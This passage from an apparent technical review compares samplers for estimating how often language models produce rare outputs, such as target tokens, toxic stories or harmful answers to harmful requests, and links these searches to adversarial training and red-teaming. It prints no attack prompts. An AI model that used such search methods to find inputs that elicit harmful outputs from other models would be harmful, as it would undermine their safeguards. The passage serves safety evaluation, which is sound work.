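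Parulekar and Liu's measure is the relevant one for a developer who has a single target and no known probabilities to calibrate against. A developer with many targets might recover part of the information by fitting a, b and c on tokens with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, which naive sampling can measure, and applying the fit to rarer tokens. The fitted b would probably be too high for the rarer tokens, but a and c might carry over. Both teams already used tokens in the 10^-5 to 10^-3 range to tune their methods, so the data for such a test should be easy to collect.

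## Which other samplers could repair these weaknesses?

Calibration can rescale a poor estimate, but it can't help when a run finds no hits. Those cases need a better search method, and red-teamers have already built many tools for finding inputs that trigger a given output. Turning such a tool into an estimator requires weighting each input x by p(x)/q(x), so we need to know the probability q(x) that the tool produces x.

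### Why an optimiser is not an estimator

A pure optimiser would start from a fixed input and keep making the single-token change that raises the target logit most, until it reached a hit. It would always end at the same input x, so q(x) = 1 and the weighted estimate is p(x). This is a valid lower bound on P, because x belongs to the failure region, but it is too small to be useful. If an input consists of 33 equally likely hexadecimal characters, each hit has a probability of about 2 × 10^-40. A million different hits would give a lower bound of only 2 × 10^-34, even if the true value of P were 10^-7.

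Starting the optimiser from random inputs gives a wider q, but nobody can compute that q. The probability of ending at x is the total probability of all the starting inputs that lead to x, and finding them would require running the optimiser from every possible input. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the optimiser Wu and Hilton built MHIS from, has this problem. The Metropolis–Hastings acceptance rule solves it by making q known up to the constant Z, so every recorded input has a weight.

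### Lowering an estimate amounts to adversarial training

A developer who can estimate P will usually want to reduce it, and could do so by training the model to lower the estimate. Since hits have no useful gradient, the training would need a smooth substitute. But an importance sampling estimate is a sum over the hits the sampler found, so training can lower it only by changing the model's output on those inputs. Wu and Hilton point out that this is essentially adversarial training, where developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and use them as extra training data. The importance weights also measure how much each hit matters.

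Such training can only be as thorough as the search. In the earlier example, where twelve "a"s or twelve "b"s trigger the target token, a proposal tilted towards "a" would supply only "a" hits. Training on them could reduce that proposal's estimate to zero while leaving the "b" hits, which make up half of the original P. A fresh run of ITGIS would probably find the "b" route, but it wouldn't find one that depends on a secret password. Wu and Hilton cite evidence that adversarial training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others. This is partly why they remain interested in methods like QLD, whose estimates could in principle guide training without anyone finding a hit.

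### Reaching a rare event in steps

MHIS goes straight from p to a strongly tilted distribution and must then estimate Z. Multilevel splitting needs neither a tilt nor a normalising constant. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues used it in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) to estimate how often random inputs make a neural network violate a required property. GA-AMLS applies the same procedure to activations instead of inputs. Each input gets a score, which must be at least 0 exactly when the input is a hit. Each round keeps the inputs that score at or above a cutoff, such as the top 10%, and replaces the rest with copies of them. Metropolis–Hastings moves then change the copies without letting any score fall below the cutoff. The rounds end when the cutoff reaches 0.

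If 10% of samples pass each stage, a probability of 10^-7 is the product of seven factors of 0.1, each easy to measure. Webb and colleagues used no gradients, and their networks were deterministic, so all the randomness was in the inputs.

For a target token, the natural score is the target logit minus the highest other logit, similar to the score Webb and colleagues used for misclassified images. This difference would correct a mismatch in ITGIS and MHIS, which favour inputs with a high target logit even when another logit rises with it. The moves would also be simple when input positions are independent, because if a move redraws the token at position i from pᵢ, the probabilities in the acceptance ratio cancel. The algorithm then accepts the new input whenever its score passes the cutoff.

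The main test checked 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that exactly 172 of them can be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while naive sampling with 10^10 inputs missed the eight rarest. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, against 3 minutes for naive sampling. For the other 328, both methods correctly returned zero.

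These inputs had only six numbers each, but every round used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 moves per input. That is 10 million model calls per round, about 150 times Wu and Hilton's total budget of 65,536. With that budget, 1,000 inputs and P = 10^-7, each input would get about ten moves per round. Ten single-token moves can change at most ten of the 33 positions, so many copies would remain close to their originals. Webb and colleagues found that images with more pixels needed more moves per round. They suggested using gradients to make the moves more effective, and the MHIS move rule could do this for tokens.

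Splitting is unbiased if the moves sample perfectly and the score varies continuously. The earlier example with three matching tokens shows why continuity matters. If the score is the number of matching pairs, 99.7% of inputs from p have no pair and tie for the lowest score. A cutoff meant to pass the top 10% would fall within this tie, and the algorithm would never progress. A fixed cutoff at one matching pair would avoid this by dividing the 10^-6 probability into two steps with probabilities of about 0.003 and 0.00033. In a real model, the other tokens would also affect the score and break such ties, but the early rounds might then select inputs for differences unrelated to matching.

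When no hit exists, the cutoff never reaches 0, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which was e^-250 (about 10^-109) in one experiment. A zero from splitting is more informative than a zero from ITGIS, because the splitting search kept raising its score through many rounds without reaching a hit, while the ITGIS search may have made no progress at all. Splitting can still underestimate P badly if its early rounds discard the inputs that would have led to most of the hits.

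Eshra and colleagues use subset simulation, a form of splitting, on models that they can access only through text. A fixed procedure converts a list of random numbers into the tokens of each prompt, using the embeddings of a separate, open model. Small changes to the numbers tend to give related prompts, so the sampler can move between them without gradients or logits. The models under test always choose their most likely next token, so the randomness is again in the inputs. The method found very long or repetitive answers, and estimated their probability, with as few as 200 model runs. The tests covered ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

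Length and repetition are matters of degree, so the sampler can use the text alone to rank answers by how close they are to the threshold. When the target is a single token, the text shows only whether the model produced it. Without logits, the sampler could not rank the misses, and the method would reduce to naive sampling.

### Learning the proposal from hits

ITGIS depends on approximate gradients and a well-chosen temperature. Kim, Gu and colleagues use neither in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), although their proposal also treats every position separately. They studied school mathematics problems written as templates, with slots for names and numbers. Each template gave about 100,000 problems, and a hit was a problem the model got wrong. The randomness is mainly in the inputs, because a majority vote over several of the model's random answers decides each problem.

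Their sampler uses the cross-entropy method. It draws problems from the current proposal, keeps the hits and computes their importance weights. The new probability of value v in slot i is

qᵢ(v) = (total weight of the hits with v in slot i) / (total weight of all hits).

With enough samples, this gives the independent proposal that minimises KL(q*‖q), the criterion Angell and colleagues used to choose among altered models. Kim and colleagues also mix in some draws from p to keep the weights bounded.

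The method works well when a few values cause most of the errors. For example, about 82% of one model's errors on a template about juggling involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than naive sampling to estimate the failure rate. On another template, it needed 3.7 times fewer runs when the final answer came from a vote over four answers, and 16 times fewer with a vote over sixteen. The gain increased because voting removes accidental errors and leaves the systematic ones.

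The failure rates were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, so ordinary sampling could find the first hits. At P = 10^-7, the first round would almost certainly produce no hits, and the algorithm would then leave q unchanged. ITGIS could perhaps find the first hits, and the cross-entropy update could then refine the proposal without a temperature. This still would not help with the three matching tokens, for which the best independent proposal is p.

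### Steering partial sequences

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo can account for dependencies between tokens without running a Markov chain. It builds each sequence from left to right and uses a learned function, called a twist, to score how promising the partial sequence is. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) applied it to a model's answers to a fixed prompt.

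For a yes-or-no event, the best possible twist ψ is the probability that the sequence becomes a hit if p supplies the remaining tokens. The sampler draws the next token v with probability proportional to

p(v | tokens so far) · ψ(tokens so far, v).

With exact twists, every finished sequence is a hit and has a weight of exactly P.

The example of three matching tokens shows what this could do for inputs. After the first token, ψ is 10^-6 whichever token it is, so the sampler draws that token from p. After the second, ψ is 10^-3 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise, so the sampler always repeats the first token, and it does the same for the third. The weight is 1 · 10^-3 · 10^-3 = 10^-6, which equals P. This is the ideal proposal, which no independent-token method can produce, and the sampler can draw from it directly, with no burn-in or unknown Z. The ITGIS tilt corresponds to a crude twist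 that scores each token independently of the others.

Learned twists are never exact, so the algorithm builds many sequences in parallel. At each step it can copy sequences with high weights and drop those with low ones. It estimates P by multiplying together the average weight from each step. The estimate's expected value is P however poor the twists are, but poor twists make it noisy.

With copying, we can't compute the probability that a particular sequence ends up in the final set, because that would require a sum over all the possible sets. The estimate is still unbiased because its weights account for every draw and copy. An intractable q(x) rules out most optimisers, but a search can therefore still be used if we can weight its entire history correctly.

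Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories. The rare event was a story that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, and finding one by direct sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. When the twists guided the choice of tokens, the sampler gave accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer sequences. Copying and dropping sequences then made no difference, because the twists had already steered each one. The randomness is in the outputs, and the method uses gradients to train the network that computes the twists, not to score replacement tokens as ITGIS does.

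Learning the twists requires hits, or at least near misses, and training a separate network for each target token would take a lot of compute. For a different task, Zhao and colleagues trained one network for many targets by giving it the target as an extra input. Ordinary samples could train such a network for the ITGIS problem, because every input drawn from p is a hit for whatever token the model outputs. But the rarest tokens would never appear as targets in the training data, so the network would have to generalise to them.

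Zhao and colleagues also offer a check on the sampler. The average logarithm of an unbiased estimate is at most log P. If each run also includes one exact draw from q* (a hit drawn in proportion to p), the average logarithm is at least log P. A wide gap shows that the sampler is missing part of q*. In the two-route example with the tilt towards "a", runs of 65,536 inputs would give a lower bound of about half of P and an upper bound of about 9,000 times P. Drawing a first hit from p takes about 1/P attempts, so the check is impractical for a new rare target. It would be easy to run on Wu and Hilton's targets, since the hits in their reference sample of 2^32 inputs are exact draws from q*.

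### Combining several temperatures

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses tilted distributions and Metropolis–Hastings, as MHIS does, but applies them to outputs rather than inputs. The prompt stays fixed, and each step cuts the current answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending, which requires no gradients. The tilt starts weak and increases over ten settings, so each stage begins close to the distribution it is meant to sample.

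The samples from all the settings then contribute to one estimate. In the notation for MHIS, let a share αₖ of the samples come from temperature Tₖ, whose normalising constant is Zₖ. Each sample gets the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σ αₖ · exp(Mₜ(x)/Tₖ) / Zₖ,

where the sum runs over all the temperatures. The constants are unknown, but each one must satisfy

Zⱼ = average of w(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/Tⱼ) over all the samples.

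Solving these equations together gives every Zₖ, and P̂ is the average of w(x)h(x). This method, called MBAR, extends bridge sampling from two distributions to many. Dorman and colleagues include 200,000 answers drawn without any tilt, about 3% of the roughly 7 million samples they kept. The untilted term in the sum keeps every weight below about 35, which removes the harmonic mean's sensitivity to a few extreme samples.

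Dorman and colleagues measured how often a story-writing model with 8 million parameters produces text that is very hard to read. They generated about 400 million tokens by direct sampling and about as many with the tilted walks. With the walks, they could measure probability densities orders of magnitude lower than with direct sampling, and the confidence intervals were much narrower. But the intervals don't fully capture the error. Doubling the length of the walks changed some estimates for the rarest outputs by nearly their full value, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude of these estimates. They conclude that longer walks would help more than additional ones, because additional walks don't reduce the bias from slow mixing.

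They also discard every tilt at which the walks differ too much, using a standard statistic that compares the variation between walks with the variation within them. This would flag the "New York" example where neither word helps by itself, because some walks find the phrase and others don't. It would not reveal a phrase that no walk had found. It would also miss walks stuck at different matching triples if it were applied to the target logit, because all the triples have the same logit.

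### Starting from a model that misbehaves

Angell and colleagues sample from a model altered to misbehave, so they start near the hits and don't have to discover them step by step. The randomness is in the outputs, and drawing and weighting an answer requires no gradients.

Long answers create the same problem as irrelevant positions do in ITGIS, because every extra token multiplies the weight by another random factor. In some versions of the proposal, Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by using the altered model to generate only the beginning of an answer. The original model generates the rest, and those tokens each contribute a factor of exactly 1 to the weight.

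They also mix the original model's probabilities into the choice of each token, so the proposal can produce every answer the original can. This protects less than a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of whole answers from the original model. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. Giving the original model a 10% share of each token instead multiplies the limit by 10 for every token the mixture writes, so it reaches 10^100 for a hundred tokens.

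The main test used one proposal for all 313 harmful requests, after tuning it on a tenth of them. This avoids the separate search for each target that makes ITGIS and MHIS require so much computation. The reported saving of 10 to 20 times comes from comparisons with 10,000 ordinary samples per request. At a probability of 10^-4, that many samples would contain one harmful answer on average, which is too few to judge how accurate the method is for the rarest cases.

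### Reallocating effort without a new proposal

The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues draws every token from the original model. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers, each with a share of the total probability. At regular checkpoints, it sorts them into groups and adjusts the groups to about the same size. A promising but improbable group gets extra copies, which divide the group's probability. A large group of ordinary answers loses some members, and the remaining ones take over their probability. The final estimate is the total probability of the answers that turn out to be hits, and it is unbiased however the groups are formed.

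Grouping by the model's internal activations early on, and by a toxicity score later, worked best. The method needs no gradients and no training, and its randomness is in the outputs. Liu and colleagues compared it with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the altered-model method on toxic stories. The table gives their results for one prompt, from 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. The last row gives values for naive sampling with the same budget, calculated from its formulas.

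| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs returning zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10^-5 | 4.31 × 10^-5 | 12.5% |
| Altered model | 1.67 × 10^-5 | 3.72 × 10^-5 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, best version | 1.29 × 10^-5 | 2.00 × 10^-5 | 2.9% |
| Naive sampling (calculated) | 1.24 × 10^-5 | 2.94 × 10^-5 | 84% |

The best weighted ensemble has about the same variance as naive sampling with twice as many samples, while the other two methods have higher variance than naive sampling. All three return zero estimates far less often. Any of them would therefore help a lot if a user has time for only a single run, but would help little if the user averages hundreds of runs.

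The averages don't show which method is most accurate. The reference probability of 1.24 × 10^-5 comes from 13 hits in about a million samples, so its relative error is about 28%. The "best version" is also the best of several versions, and grouping by the toxicity score alone did worse than naive sampling.

A second comparison used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The weighted ensemble was off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the altered model and 54% to 100% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. But the harmful answers had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough that naive sampling with the same budget of five runs of 1,024 samples would typically be off by 7% to 28%. The test shows that the weighted ensemble can work on a larger model, but not that it beats naive sampling there.

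The weighted ensemble showed its clearest advantage when Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after the runs had finished, which made the event more than six times as likely. They reused the old samples to estimate the new probability. The weighted ensemble's estimates were off by 1% to 14%. The two methods with special proposals gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on the original event and rarely sampled the newly included stories.

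### Would the gains carry over to inputs?

Apparently no one has published a test of these samplers on the benchmark for ITGIS and MHIS. Parulekar and Liu compared GA-AMLS only with Wu and Hilton's methods. Dorman and colleagues considered direct sampling the only method comparable with theirs, because ITGIS and MHIS vary the prompt while theirs varies the answer.

The reported savings don't transfer directly, because searching over inputs is a different problem from searching over outputs. A toxic story often becomes recognisable while the model is still writing it, so a sampler can use the partial story to guide its search. In Wu and Hilton's problem, the event happens only after the model has read the whole input, and half of a random string may be little help in predicting the token that will follow the full string. In the example with three matching tokens at the end, everything before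 them is irrelevant, so a sampler that works from left to right gets no useful signal until the second-to-last token.

That signal can be enough. Suppose a weighted ensemble builds 10,000 such inputs by drawing tokens from p. By the second-to-last token, about ten of them have the first matching pair. If these ten form their own group and get half of the places, the ensemble will hold about 5,000 copies of them, and about five copies will become hits when the last token is drawn from p. Naive sampling would produce 0.01 hits on average from 10,000 inputs. The ensemble has this advantage only if the model's activations separate inputs with a matching pair from the rest.

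Changing the input distribution would make the two problems more alike. Wu and Hilton suggest replacing independent tokens with text generated by a separate language model. The inputs would then be that model's outputs, so samplers designed for outputs could run on it, and the tested model's response would determine what counts as a hit. The prompts would also look more like those that users send. ITGIS couldn't use such a distribution in its present form, because it requires independent positions. MHIS could, but changing one token would alter the probabilities of all the tokens after it, and the acceptance rule would have to include the generating model's probabilities for the whole text.
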